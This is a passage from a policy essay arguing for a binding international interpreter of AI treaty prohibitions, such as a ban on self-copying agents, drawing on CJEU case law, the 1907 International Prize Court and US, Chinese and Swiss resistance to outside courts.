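In December 2016 the Supreme Court ruled for Ajos and against Rasmussen's estate, with one of the nine judges dissenting. The majority found that the Danish statute could not be interpreted as the CJEU required. It then examined the act by which parliament had approved EU membership, and concluded that parliament had never agreed to let an unwritten principle of this kind override Danish law in a private dispute. The judges would therefore have exceeded their powers by setting the statute aside. The ruling had little practical effect because parliament had amended the law in 2015. The Commission did not take Denmark to court.

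The European Central Bank (ECB) began buying government bonds on a large scale in 2015. German claimants argued that it was making economic policy, which the treaties leave mainly to governments. The German Federal Constitutional Court referred the question to the CJEU, which upheld the programme in December 2018. On 5 May 2020 the German judges voted seven to one to reject that answer. They held that the CJEU had accepted the bank's stated aim without weighing the programme's effects on savers, house prices and weak companies. In their view, the CJEU's reasoning was so hard to follow that the judgment exceeded its powers and did not bind Germany. They ruled that Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB showed within three months that the programme was proportionate.

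The purchases never stopped. The ECB supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July 2020, and in 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected an attempt to enforce its judgment further. The Commission opened infringement proceedings in June 2021 and closed them in December, after the German government affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to use all available means to prevent another such judgment. It is unclear how the government could keep this promise, since it cannot give orders to the Constitutional Court.

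Two judgments of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal went much further by rejecting whole lines of CJEU case law. On 14 July 2021 the Tribunal held that the EU had no power to order Poland to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. On 7 October it declared that parts of the EU treaties, as the CJEU interprets them, are unconstitutional. These include the rule that lets national courts examine whether a judge was lawfully appointed.

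The Commission sued, and on 18 December 2025 the CJEU ruled against Poland. According to the CJEU's case-law digest for that month, this was its first infringement judgment about a constitutional court's rejection of basic principles of the EU's legal order. The CJEU held that deciding how far the EU's powers extend requires interpreting the treaties, and that it has the final say on their interpretation. National courts may determine what limits their constitution places on joining the EU, but once a state has joined, the treaties bind it with no reservations except those in its accession terms. A national court that thinks a CJEU ruling ignores its country's national identity must send the CJEU another question. The CJEU also held that the Tribunal was not an independent court, because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three of its judges and its president.

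Poland had a new government by then, which accepted all of the Commission's complaints. The opposition did not accept them, and a former prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation" of power, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). If Poland does not comply, the Commission can ask the CJEU to impose a financial penalty.

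### The argument over ultra vires review

Ultra vires review, a national court's claim that it may disregard central rulings exceeding the powers states conferred, has a serious defence. Parliaments ratify a text that gives an international body only certain powers. If that body alone decides where its powers end, it can acquire new ones without any parliament's consent. Brussels Signal's *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025), an opinion article, makes this objection to the judgment on Poland, arguing that no treaty authorises the CJEU to determine the limits of its own authority. A national court's threat to refuse a ruling can also restrain the central court, as *Taricco* shows.

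The German version of the doctrine contains safeguards. Since 2010 the Constitutional Court has required that the CJEU first have a chance to rule on the question, and that the excess be both obvious and important enough to shift power from the states to the EU. But the bond case suggests that this wording does not constrain the court much. The judges called an error obvious although the CJEU's 15-member Grand Chamber and one of their own colleagues had not seen it.

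The case against the doctrine is stronger for a shared prohibition. If every state's highest court can overrule the interpreter, the prohibition means only what the least willing court accepts. A national court is no more neutral about the limits of its own powers than the CJEU is about the limits of the EU's. The Polish case also shows that a government can fill such a court with its supporters and then use it against an outside ruling. In 2021 the French government asked its Council of State to review whether the CJEU had exceeded its powers in a case about telephone and internet records. The Council of State declined and instead looked for a reading of the CJEU's judgments that France could accept.

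### How often courts comply

Such refusals are rare. The political scientist Stacy Nyikos reported in 2003 that in well over nine cases in ten, national courts followed the preliminary rulings they received. Jasper Krommendijk, a Dutch legal scholar, interviewed judges at the highest Dutch courts and described them in 2019 as critically obedient. They complained about unclear or poorly reasoned answers but almost always applied them.

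Other research suggests that these figures overstate how well the system works. Lisa Conant argued in *Justice Contained* (2002) that governments often obey a ruling in the case at hand while ignoring what it implies for similar cases. Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla found in 2008 that the CJEU was less likely to rule against a government when other governments supported that government's position. They attributed this partly to the court's fear of defiance, though Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell disputed that interpretation of the data. If Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla are right, some of the compliance occurs because the court avoids giving orders it expects states to resist.

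Conant's finding is more worrying for an AI treaty, because State B could withdraw the one agent that led to the reference and leave competing agents running.

### Binding, advisory or follow-or-explain

A third option, between a binding ruling and an advisory opinion, would require national authorities to follow the interpreter's reading or publish their reasons for departing from it. Norwegian courts do roughly this by custom, and EU banking law sets a similar written rule for regulators. When the European Banking Authority issues a guideline, each national supervisor has two months to confirm that it will comply or explain why not, and the Authority publishes the names of those that refuse.

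The table applies each option to State B's court after the interpreter has adopted State A's stricter reading.

| Legal force | What the court must do | What it can do if it disagrees | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Apply the stricter reading | Ask again with new evidence or arguments | A mistaken ruling takes effect in every country |
| Follow or explain | Apply it, or publish strong reasons for refusing | Clear the agent openly | Two readings continue, though everyone knows of the conflict |
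| Advisory | Consider it | Clear the agent and say little | Two readings continue, perhaps unnoticed |

The two weaker options mainly help states that want a lenient reading. A red line normally sets a minimum, so a government that finds a ruling too permissive can pass a stricter law without contradicting the interpreter. Only a state that wants to allow more than the ruling permits needs the freedom to depart from it, and that may well be the state where the developer is based.

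A drafter should therefore begin with a binding ruling. If states will not accept one, follow-or-explain is a better fallback than a purely advisory opinion, provided the treaty limits the right to depart from the interpreter's answer. Only a state's highest court should be able to depart, and only after asking the interpreter a second time. In *Fosen-Linjen* and *Taricco*, the second question produced an answer that the national court could accept. A court that departs should also have to send its reasons to the treaty's register, where other states and developers can read them.

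The central clause of the binding version could be short:

> A ruling on the meaning of a prohibition binds the courts and regulators of every party, but any court may refer the question again if it has new evidence or a new argument. The ruling applies from the date the prohibition took effect, but it reopens a final judgment only in favour of a person whom a court or regulator has punished. Courts and regulators may punish conduct from before the ruling only if that conduct was unlawful on every reasonable reading of the prohibition.

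Under this clause, State A could keep its order against the agent, and State B would have to stop the company from running it. Neither state could fine the company for the copies its agent made on the night the data centre failed.

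## Getting states to accept an outside interpreter

In the EU, a ruling that binds every member state's courts is credible because those courts already accept, with occasional refusals, that EU law overrides national law. The parties to an AI treaty would have no such established practice to rely on. Governments came closest to placing a global court above national ones in 1907, but the plan failed.

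### The International Prize Court

When a navy captured a merchant ship in wartime, the captor's courts decided whether the capture was lawful, so a neutral shipowner had to sue a country at war before that country's judges. Governments agreed at the Hague peace conference of 1907 to add an international court of appeal.

The *Convention (XII) relative to the Creation of an International Prize Court* (1907) allowed a neutral owner to appeal in person, unless the owner's government forbade it or took over the case. The owner could argue that the national court had got the facts or the law wrong. If the national courts had not finished within two years, the owner could go directly to the international court, which could annul the capture and order the ship's return. Naval officers could sit with the judges but not vote, and engineers might have the same role in an AI chamber.

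Thirty-three governments signed, but the United States then found a constitutional problem. Article III of its Constitution vests the judicial power in "one supreme Court", and a court whose decisions another court can reverse is arguably not supreme. The Americans' solution, which the British foreign secretary described in a written answer (Hansard, 1909), was for the owner to start a new case before the international court instead of appealing. If the owner won, the judges would award compensation.

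Governments adopted this idea in the *Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1910). A state with constitutional difficulties could declare that claimants might sue it only for damages. The international court could then make the state pay for an illegal capture but could not "reverse or affirm" the national court's decision. The US Senate approved the arrangement in February 1911.

Britain needed a statute to join the International Prize Court, and on 12 December 1911 the House of Lords voted the bill down by 145 to 53. According to Hansard (1911), Lord Charles Beresford, an admiral, had complained in *The Times* that Britain would be handing its maritime rights to "a foreign Court". Lord Selborne, who led the opposition to the bill, was willing to accept an international court but not this one. He objected that some of its 15 judges would come from landlocked countries and that Britain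 would appoint only one, although the British Empire owned half the world's merchant shipping. Smaller states had the opposite complaint, that the convention gave eight great powers permanent seats and made everyone else take turns. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the establishment of an International Prize Court* page lists eight signatories that attached reservations to the article setting out this arrangement.

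The peers also disliked the rules the court would apply. A companion text, the Declaration of London, let a navy seize some cargoes bound for an enemy "base" or "fortified place" but did not define either term. Britain relied on imported food, so it had reason to worry about how foreign judges would interpret them. The government offered to delay the court's opening until the other powers had accepted Britain's definitions, but only on the day of the vote.

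The Dutch database lists no ratifications of the convention and only signatures for the *Additional Protocol to the Convention*, and the court never opened. Governments had found a way round the American constitutional objection within three years, so the more serious obstacles were political questions about who would sit on the bench and what the vague words meant. Negotiators of an AI treaty should settle both questions before they ask any parliament to vote. They could attach an agreed list of examples to the treaty to specify whether a standing instruction authorises an agent's copies.

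### The United States

A preliminary reference would have avoided the American objection of 1907, because the national court keeps its case and nobody reverses its judgment. But American judges have since objected to letting an outside court decide what a treaty means, which a reference does require.

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police to tell an arrested foreigner about the right to contact a consulate. In cases brought by Germany and Mexico, the ICJ held that American courts could not reject a prisoner's complaint under this rule just because it was late, if the authorities had caused the delay by not informing the prisoner. Mario Bustillo, a prisoner in Virginia, relied on those judgments in *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006). The U.S. Supreme Court gave the ICJ's reading "respectful consideration" but declined to follow it.

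The majority's first reason was that nothing in the ICJ's structure suggested that governments meant its interpretations to bind American courts, since its judgments bind only the parties to each case. An AI treaty could deal with that by stating plainly that its interpreter's rulings bind national courts. The second reason is harder to address in a treaty's wording. The majority held that if a treaty has effect as federal law, deciding what it means is the job of the American judiciary under its "one supreme Court".

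Two years later, in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a judgment that did bind the United States. The ICJ had ordered it to reconsider the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans, including José Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, and Texas refused. The justices upheld the refusal by six votes to three. They held that the ICJ's judgment created an international obligation but would be law in American courts only if Congress made it so, and that the president could not do this alone. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

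By then no other country could bring such a case, because the United States had withdrawn from the optional protocol under which Germany and Mexico had sued. That protocol gave the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes about the consular convention. The United States withdrew on 7 March 2005, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, a week after Bush told the state courts to obey the ICJ, but it remained a party to the convention itself.

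*Medellín* still leaves room for an AI treaty, because the majority accepted that Congress can turn international obligations into domestic law. In trade, Congress has even let panels of American and Canadian experts replace American courts in reviewing duties on Canadian goods. The system began in 1989, and later agreements extended it to Mexico. The panels apply American law, and the American agency that set the duty must comply with their decisions. Companies have challenged the system under Article III, but no court has ruled on the merits.

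Import duties are a favourable case, because Congress has wide control over them and disputes about them do not send anyone to prison. Article III would be a greater obstacle if a foreign ruling decided whether an engineer was guilty of a crime. It would be safer for Congress to authorise an American agency to define "replicate autonomously" in a regulation, and to require the agency to adopt the interpreter's reading within, say, 60 days unless Congress objected. American judges would then apply an American regulation. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes, but it accepted that Congress may expressly give an agency power to define a term. Opponents would argue that Congress had handed its power to foreigners, and it is uncertain how the Court would rule.

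The 1910 protocol suggests a fallback. If an American court departed from the interpreter's reading, its judgment would stand, but the United States would owe compensation to anyone abroad whom the agent harmed. Other parties could also exclude the agent from their markets without breaching trade rules.

None of this helps if the president and Congress do not want a treaty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

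### China

China objects to compulsory adjudication, whatever its design. According to Moynihan's *China's Evolving Approach to International Dispute Settlement* (2017), it usually opts out when a treaty sends disputes to an international court. It did so, for example, when it joined the UN conventions on racial discrimination and on discrimination against women. It has never accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, although the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that does. Moynihan attributes this reluctance partly to the unequal treaties that foreign powers forced on China in the 19th century, and partly to China's lack of experience in international litigation.

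The dispute over the South China Sea confirmed Chinese officials' suspicions. The Philippines began an arbitration in January 2013 under the Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 2006, China had declared that it excluded disputes over maritime boundaries from such arbitration, and its *Position Paper of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (2014) challenged the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal decided that some of the Philippines' claims fell outside the exclusion, and in July 2016 it found that China's historical claims had no legal basis. China refused to take part and rejected the result. *Chinese official on sea row* (2015) reports that Xu Hong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's treaty department, had insisted that all parties must agree on how to settle a dispute.

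For an AI treaty, the tribunal's treatment of China's 2006 declaration matters more than its rulings on the islands. China had used the declaration to try to limit the tribunal's power in advance, and the tribunal then decided how far that limit reached. Chinese negotiators would probably want any exclusion in an AI treaty to be written so that no judge could narrow it.

China has behaved differently in trade. It is one of the most active litigants at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where adjudication is compulsory, and in 2020 it joined the EU and others in a substitute appeal system after the WTO's appeals body stopped working. Moynihan argues that China accepts adjudication when it expects the benefits to exceed the economic and political drawbacks. Trade law protects Chinese exporters in every member's market. A ban on self-copying agents offers China less, unless it also secures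 market access for Chinese AI products.

China already has a preliminary reference procedure. When Britain returned Hong Kong in 1997, Hong Kong kept its common law courts under a constitution called the Basic Law. Article 158(3) requires Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal to refer certain questions about the Basic Law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, part of China's legislature, before giving a final judgment. Chan (2014), in *Implementing China and Hong Kong's Preliminary Reference System*, notes that the drafters expressly took the idea from the European Community's procedure. But they replaced the central court with the Standing Committee.

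Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal has used the procedure once, in *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. FG Hemisphere Associates LLC* (2011). An American investment fund had bought the right to collect an old debt for building power lines in the Congo. By November 2010 the fund claimed nearly $126 million. It wanted to seize $104 million that Chinese railway companies were due to pay the Congo for a mining project. The Congo replied that Hong Kong's courts could not hear a claim against a foreign state. Hong Kong had allowed such claims over commercial dealings before 1997, while China allowed none.

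Three of the five judges thought that Hong Kong had to follow China's policy, but that they had to refer the point first. Their test, set out in a government paper, the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *The Interpretation of the Basic Law by the Standing Committee* (2012), has three parts:

- the provision concerns matters for the central government, or its relationship with Hong Kong
- the court needs to interpret the provision to decide the case
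- the point is at least arguable

The court sent four questions to Beijing on 30 June 2011. The Standing Committee answered on 26 August and agreed with the majority's provisional view. The court gave its final judgment on 8 September. Justice Bokhary opened his dissent by describing the case as a decision on judicial independence.

The procedure was fast and the court obeyed, but the interpreter was not neutral. China's foreign ministry had already sent letters stating its position on immunity, and the legislature of the same state then decided whether Hong Kong's courts had to follow that position. The Standing Committee can also interpret the Basic Law whenever it likes. Jiang and Villalta Puig (2018), in *Article 158(3) of the Hong Kong Basic Law*, counted five interpretations, only one of which a court had requested. The South China Morning Post reported that this was still the only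 request 25 years after the handover.

Scholars disagree about why Hong Kong's judges refer questions so rarely. Jiang and Villalta Puig think the judges have adopted confusing tests to avoid references, and recommend importing the EU's exceptions, including acte clair. Chan objects that acte clair does not suit Hong Kong. The EU's procedure is meant to make law uniform, and national judges there can learn to reason as the CJEU does. Article 158(3) is also meant to keep two legal systems apart, and a common law judge has neither the training nor the authority to predict what a socialist legislature would consider obvious.

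Chan's point also applies to a global treaty. A judge in Texas or Shenzhen can call an answer obvious only if the interpreter uses methods the judge knows. The treaty should therefore list those methods, starting with the Vienna Convention's rules, and require the interpreter to give full reasons. The Hong Kong model would reassure Chinese officials only if Beijing chose the interpreter, which no other large state would accept.

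### Non-members that accepted the CJEU

The EU has persuaded several non-member countries to sign treaties accepting the CJEU's interpretations of EU law. Under each treaty, a panel of arbitrators settles disputes between the EU and the other country, but when the outcome depends on the meaning of EU law, the panel must ask the CJEU to interpret it.

| Treaty | Who can send questions to the CJEU | What the answer binds | Status in early December 2026 |
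|---|---|---|---|
| UK withdrawal agreement | Arbitrators; UK courts in a few fields | The arbitrators or the UK court | In force since 2020 |
| EU–Ukraine association agreement | Arbitrators, on rules Ukraine has agreed to copy from the EU | The arbitrators | Fully in force since 2017 |
| Swiss–EU package | Arbitrators, on concepts of EU law | The arbitrators | Not yet in force |

The EU insisted on these clauses because the CJEU does not let any other tribunal give binding interpretations of EU law. The United Kingdom accepted them because it wanted an orderly departure, and Ukraine and Switzerland because they wanted access to the EU's market. The United Kingdom kept the CJEU out of ordinary trade disputes in its later trade agreement with the EU. In May 2025, however, it accepted the CJEU as the final authority on EU law in planned agreements on food standards and carbon trading, which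 would remove barriers for British exporters.

The right to refer has rarely been used under these treaties either. The only reference to the CJEU seems to be the one a UK court made in *Crossryn*. In 2020, arbitrators decided a dispute over Ukraine's ban on timber exports without asking the CJEU.

Switzerland shows how hard it is to persuade voters to accept an outside interpreter. Opponents of the CJEU's role warn against "foreign judges", a phrase that recalls the Federal Charter of 1291, in which three Alpine communities promised to accept no judge from outside their valleys. In 2018, supporters of an initiative to put the Swiss constitution above international treaties used the slogan "Swiss law instead of foreign judges", and 66% of voters rejected the initiative. But in 2021 the government abandoned a draft agreement with the EU, partly because of opposition to the CJEU's role.

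Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a new package in December 2024. It keeps a role for the CJEU but adds safeguards. Swiss courts, including the Federal Supreme Court, would still apply the agreements in Switzerland but would not refer questions to the CJEU. Only the arbitrators could do that, and only if they needed the answer. Each side would appoint the same number of arbitrators, who would then choose a chair. If Switzerland lost a dispute and still refused to comply, the EU could take countermeasures, but the arbitrators could review whether these were proportionate. The Swiss government expects voters to decide on the package in 2027 or later.

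The Swiss have a better argument against the CJEU than they would against a court interpreting an AI treaty, because no Swiss judge sits on the CJEU, while the parties to an AI treaty would elect the court's judges together. But the EU could offer its neighbours a market of 450 million people, and an AI treaty needs some comparable benefit. The most plausible one is that a system cleared under the treaty in one member country could be sold in all of them without a second investigation.

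### Courts that lost their powers

Governments can also take away a court's power to answer references. The Court of the Eurasian Economic Community, which opened in Minsk in 2012, could answer questions from the highest courts of its member states, including Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. When those governments founded the Eurasian Economic Union, they replaced the court in January 2015 with one that cannot take questions directly from national courts. Member states and the union's bodies can ask the new court for clarifications, but these are only advisory, and the court's statute forbids it to create new rules.

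The Southern African Development Community went further. Its tribunal in Windhoek, Namibia, could answer references from national courts and hear complaints from individuals. In November 2008 it ruled for Mike Campbell and 78 other white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had taken without compensation. Zimbabwe refused to comply, and the tribunal reported this to the heads of government. In 2010 they stopped reappointing the tribunal's judges instead of putting pressure on Zimbabwe. A protocol they adopted in 2014 would limit a revived tribunal to disputes between states. In 2018 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the country's president had acted unlawfully by joining in the tribunal's suspension and signing the protocol, but the ruling could not restore the tribunal.

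A powerful state can do the same alone. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which in December 2019 no longer had enough members to hear cases.

Governments disabled the southern African tribunal in Windhoek and the WTO's Appellate Body by leaving seats empty, which needs no treaty amendment and attracts less attention than withdrawal. An AI treaty could remove this option by keeping each judge in office until a successor takes over. The southern African case is also a reason to start with modest disputes. The tribunal had been hearing cases for barely a year when it challenged Zimbabwe's government over land, the most sensitive question in the country's politics.

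### The case for keeping outsiders out

A parliament that ratifies a treaty agrees to its text, but an interpreter can later read that text in a way the parliament would have rejected. In the EU, elected legislators can respond by changing the law, as they are doing for gene editing. An AI treaty would have no legislature, so if the interpreter read "autonomously" broadly enough to cover ordinary cloud software, reversing the mistake might require the agreement of every party, including rivals that benefited from it.

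The burden would also be uneven. Most of the companies that a red line restricts are American or Chinese, while most of the judges would come from countries with no leading AI developer. Selborne's complaint about merchant shipping would sound reasonable in Washington. Compliance would be uneven too. An American court that received a binding ruling would probably apply it even against the government's wishes, whereas Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. American officials could fear being bound by a ruling that their main competitor could quietly ignore.

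Governments also know that litigants stretch treaties. *Consent and the Rule of International Law*, a Lincoln's Inn lecture by Judge Kathy-Ann Brown of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, describes how states bring part of a larger conflict to court under whichever treaty gives a court jurisdiction. One ICJ judge accused Ukraine of trying to "shoehorn" its dispute with Russia into the Genocide Convention. A state could similarly try to use a red line on AI self-copying to challenge a rival's military programme in court. Brown adds that even advisory opinions reduce a state's freedom to judge the legality of its own conduct.

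Governments resist an outside interpreter most on national security. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The CJEU still decides where that exclusion ends. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that governments that ordered telephone companies to store customers' data could not avoid EU privacy law simply by invoking national security.

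The WTO has a similar conflict. Its rules let a state take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, such as war. The United States argues that these words leave the decision entirely to the state. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed. It held, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that judges could check whether an emergency existed, although Russia won on the facts. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of steel tariffs, and the United States refused to change them.

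These are serious objections, but several of them apply to any binding treaty. Without an interpreter, compliance would still be uneven, and this would be harder to see because each government would judge its own reading. The procedure also leaves more power with the state than its critics suggest. State B's court would decide what the engineers had instructed the agent to do and whether that met the interpreter's definition. A rival government could not bring a case about a secret military programme unless a national court was already hearing one. The state's power is limited, since a precise answer from the interpreter can leave only one possible outcome, but the national court controls the evidence.

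A company may also gain from an outside interpreter. Earl Beauchamp, who presented the prize bill in 1911, pointed out that only foreign owners would bring claims in British prize courts. British owners would use the international court to appeal against the decisions of foreign prize courts. An American developer that sells an agent in 60 countries is in a similar position today. It faces 60 sets of regulators and judges, whatever the US government thinks of international courts, and a common interpreter may be its best protection against the most hostile of them.

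States can also withdraw, as the United States did in 2005 when it left the court's jurisdiction but kept the underlying rule. Drafters should follow this model by putting the reference procedure in a separate protocol, so that a government angered by a ruling can leave the procedure and remain bound by the ban on self-copying. Withdrawal should take effect after a year and should not affect questions already sent.

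### Lowering the price

From 1999, Article 35 of the Treaty on European Union let each member state decide whether its courts could refer questions about police and criminal justice to the CJEU. A state that accepted could give this right to all its courts or only to those of last instance, and states that declined could still submit observations in other countries' cases. The CJEU could not review the validity or proportionality of police operations, or how states safeguarded internal security. Roughly two-thirds of the member states accepted, but the United Kingdom, Ireland and Denmark were among those that did not. The arrangement ended in December 2014, and references on criminal justice now follow the ordinary rules in most of the EU.

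That history suggests an optional procedure can become compulsory, but the EU was already integrating in other ways. In an AI treaty, the states most likely to stay out are those whose companies benefit from a lenient reading. Letting them submit observations would at least give them a reason to follow the case law, and might make joining later less alarming.

A short list of rules that courts could refer would reduce the risk for hesitant governments. The first list could include the ban on self-copying and a ban on generating child sexual abuse material, on which governments already largely agree. A ban on mass surveillance should wait, because it would draw the interpreter into disputes about policing and intelligence almost immediately. States could add rules one at a time, and each addition would bind only those that accepted it. The drawback is that courts would continue to interpret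 the remaining prohibitions in different ways.

Security exceptions are unavoidable, but broad wording could leave the prohibition with no effect. If a state may exclude whatever "it considers" a security matter, State B could call its leading AI company a strategic asset and block every reference. But neither the United States nor China is likely to join if the interpreter can fully review such claims. A workable compromise would exclude only systems that a state's armed forces or intelligence agencies operate themselves. A minister would have to certify this in writing, and the national court could check whether the company also sold the same system commercially. The exception would then cover the army's copy of the agent but not the version that rented servers for paying customers.

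Even this exception would put some red lines completely outside the interpreter's jurisdiction. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise concerns only military systems, so no national court would refer a question about it. Governments would have to enforce such a rule through inspections and diplomacy.

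Starting with a smaller group of states looks more promising than waiting for the two largest AI powers. The EEC began with six members, and the International Criminal Court opened in 2002 without the United States, China or Russia. The United States has since sanctioned judges of that court, so such a group should expect pressure. But an AI treaty has an advantage over a criminal court, because its members can regulate what companies sell in their markets. If State A belonged to the group and State B did not, a company selling in both would still have to follow the interpreter's reading to serve customers in State A, and might find it cheaper to build one agent that complied everywhere.

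The group would need enough customers to make leaving its market expensive. The EU and a few other large economies, such as Japan, South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom, would probably have enough, though the EU would have to ensure that the interpreter did not rule on EU law. The group still could not reach an agent that its developer ran only inside State B. It would need State B's signature for that, and the separate protocol would let State B accept the ban first and the interpreter later.

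## Keeping the interpreter accountable

A government that accepts the interpreter also accepts rulings its own parliament cannot reverse. If the judges decide that an agent "replicates autonomously" whenever no person has approved the particular copy, they complete a rule that the negotiators left unfinished, and the result binds every party. Scholars have criticised the CJEU for decades for making law this way, and several of their arguments would apply more strongly to an AI treaty.

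### Objections to judge-made law

In *Legitimacy in the multilevel European polity*, the German political scientist Scharpf (2009) accepts that judges everywhere develop the law as they interpret it. In a democracy, though, parliament can usually overrule a judge's reading of a statute by simple majority. Overruling the CJEU's reading of the EU treaties requires every government to agree to an amendment and every member state to ratify it. Scharpf therefore calls the CJEU "more immune from political correction than the constitutional court of any democratic state".

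Two of Scharpf's examples are judgments of December 2007 on industrial action. In *Viking*, a Finnish union threatened to strike when a ferry company planned to re-register a ship in Estonia. In *Laval*, Swedish unions blockaded a building site because a Latvian company would not sign a Swedish wage agreement. The two treaty articles that let companies set up and provide services across borders do not mention strikes, but the CJEU held that industrial action could unlawfully restrict those freedoms.

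Techdirt's *The EU Wants To Grow Homegrown Tech* (2026), an opinion article, makes a similar complaint about *Russmedia*, a judgment of December 2025. A woman had sued a Romanian classifieds site over a false advertisement that presented her as offering sexual services. The CJEU held that the GDPR requires the site to check advertisements for sensitive personal data before publishing them. Techdirt argues that this upset the legislators' balance in the Digital Services Act, which limits platforms' liability for what users post. But the same legislators also passed the GDPR, and the CJEU had to decide how the two laws fitted together. It is often hard to tell whether judges have gone beyond what governments agreed, because the governments agreed to conflicting things.

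Governments can miss an important ruling because the dispute behind it is trivial. The CJEU developed one of its main free-trade doctrines in a case about whether Germany could ban a French liqueur for containing too little alcohol. Alter explains in *Who Are the "Masters of the Treaty"?* (1998) that judges care about doctrine over the long run, while politicians care about the immediate cost. In 1966, for example, the CJEU let importers challenge German turnover taxes under the founding treaty. The German government told customs officials and tax courts to ignore the judgment, but the tax courts refused. Government lawyers then persuaded the CJEU that a different article applied to these taxes, and the importers lost. This solved the government's immediate problem, but the principle in the 1966 judgment survived, and later litigants used it against Germany and other states. A government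 could likewise miss an important ruling on AI prohibitions by ignoring a reference about a hobbyist's chatbot.

Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, argues in *The Democratic Costs of Constitutionalisation* (2015) that the CJEU has given the EU treaties the rank of a constitution, although they are full of provisions that would be ordinary law in a state. As a result, he says, judges decide matters that elected politicians should be free to change. The argument has weakened somewhat since the CJEU began to defer more to EU legislation, and it hardly affects the EU's own AI prohibitions, which are in an ordinary regulation that legislators amended in July 2026. In a global AI treaty, however, every prohibition would have treaty rank, so Grimm's objection would apply in full.

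Organised litigants also influence which questions judges receive. In *The Ghostwriters*, Pavone (2022) argues that heavy workloads, poor training and fear for their careers make national judges reluctant to refer questions. In an interview with Krzyżanowska (2022), *Ghostwriting the European Union*, Pavone traces the early cases in Italy, France and Germany to 12 teams of lawyers. The lawyers looked for clients willing to break national laws that conflicted with European ones, and sometimes used friends or relatives instead.

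One of these lawyers, Wilma Viscardini, wanted to challenge the Italian rules that kept foreign footballers out of the country's clubs. Her husband placed a recruitment advertisement in a Belgian sports magazine for a friend, a former president of Rovigo's football club. As planned, the friend refused to pay for it and the husband sued. Viscardini wrote the briefs for both sides, as well as the questions that the local justice of the peace, another family friend, sent to the CJEU. The result was *Donà v Mantero* (1976), which helped open European football to players from other member states.

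Viscardini was promoting a cause, but many later specialists worked for large companies. *Revealing the Hidden Influencers*, Sundstrom's (2025) review of Pavone's book, reports that their firms concentrated more on competition, tax and intellectual property than on consumer protection or the environment. Lawyers in cities such as Naples and Marseille, far from the main European centres, seldom specialised in EU law. The specialists could not dictate the CJEU's answers, but they could choose the facts and the wording.

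### The defence

Defenders of the procedure reply that the CJEU cannot choose its own cases and that national judges are free to decide whether to refer a question. Pavone's evidence weakens this reply but does not refute it. In a European Parliament survey of about 7,000 judges, three-fifths did not know how to make a reference. These judges will depend on whatever draft a lawyer gives them. As well as a model order, an AI treaty could cheaply give every judge a phone number for the interpreter's registry.

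National judges can also resist a ruling. *A Quiet Revolution* (Weiler, 1994) describes how European law acquired a compliance system almost as rigorous as a federal state's between the 1960s and the 1980s. The CJEU has no police, so that system works only if national judges apply its rulings. When they object and ask again, as Italy's Constitutional Court did in *Taricco*, the CJEU has a reason to reconsider. This dialogue improves rulings, but only judges take part. A parliament that dislikes a ruling has no similar way to send it back.

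The best argument for an interpreter is that somebody will decide what the treaty means anyway. Without a court, governments would settle disputed readings by bargaining, and the state with the largest market or the leading AI company would usually prevail. Alter observes that states have equal political power before the CJEU, where each judge has one vote, and that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg have therefore tended to block attempts to weaken the court.

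In *Why States Create International Tribunals*, Helfer and Slaughter (2005) respond to the American scholars Eric Posner and John Yoo, who had argued that tribunals work better when the states in a dispute control them. Helfer and Slaughter accept that this may be true of disputes between two countries, but argue that independent judges are more useful when a treaty protects a shared resource. For example, if two states dispute the right to catch migratory fish, a tribunal that depended on them would look for a compromise acceptable to both, even if the catch harmed everyone else. In the case of the self-copying agent, States A and B might similarly agree on a lenient reading that suits their companies, while the copies spread to servers in other countries.

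Helfer and Slaughter argue that judges have "constrained independence" because governments signal, through appointments, public criticism and threats to leave, that a tribunal is nearing the limits of what they will tolerate. One of their examples was the WTO's appeals body, which scored highest for formal independence but worked under strong political constraints. Fourteen years after they wrote, the United States disabled it by blocking appointments. Political pressure can therefore restrain judges for a time and then destroy the court, so states also need less drastic ways to object.

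### Who gets a hearing

At the CJEU, written observations are the main way to object before a ruling. The parties, the member states and the Commission can file them, and since 2024 so can the European Parliament, the Council and the European Central Bank if they have a particular interest in the question. Other campaign groups, trade unions, universities and rival companies cannot file them, however much the answer affects them.

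Outsiders can take part through the national court, because the CJEU accepts anyone that court has admitted as a party. In the Irish case about transfers of Facebook data, the High Court admitted the US government, an American privacy organisation and two technology industry associations, so all four could address the CJEU. This route depends on national procedure and on outsiders hearing about a case early enough. An AI treaty should instead let anyone with relevant evidence apply directly to the interpreter, subject to a page limit and a duty to disclose who paid for the submission.

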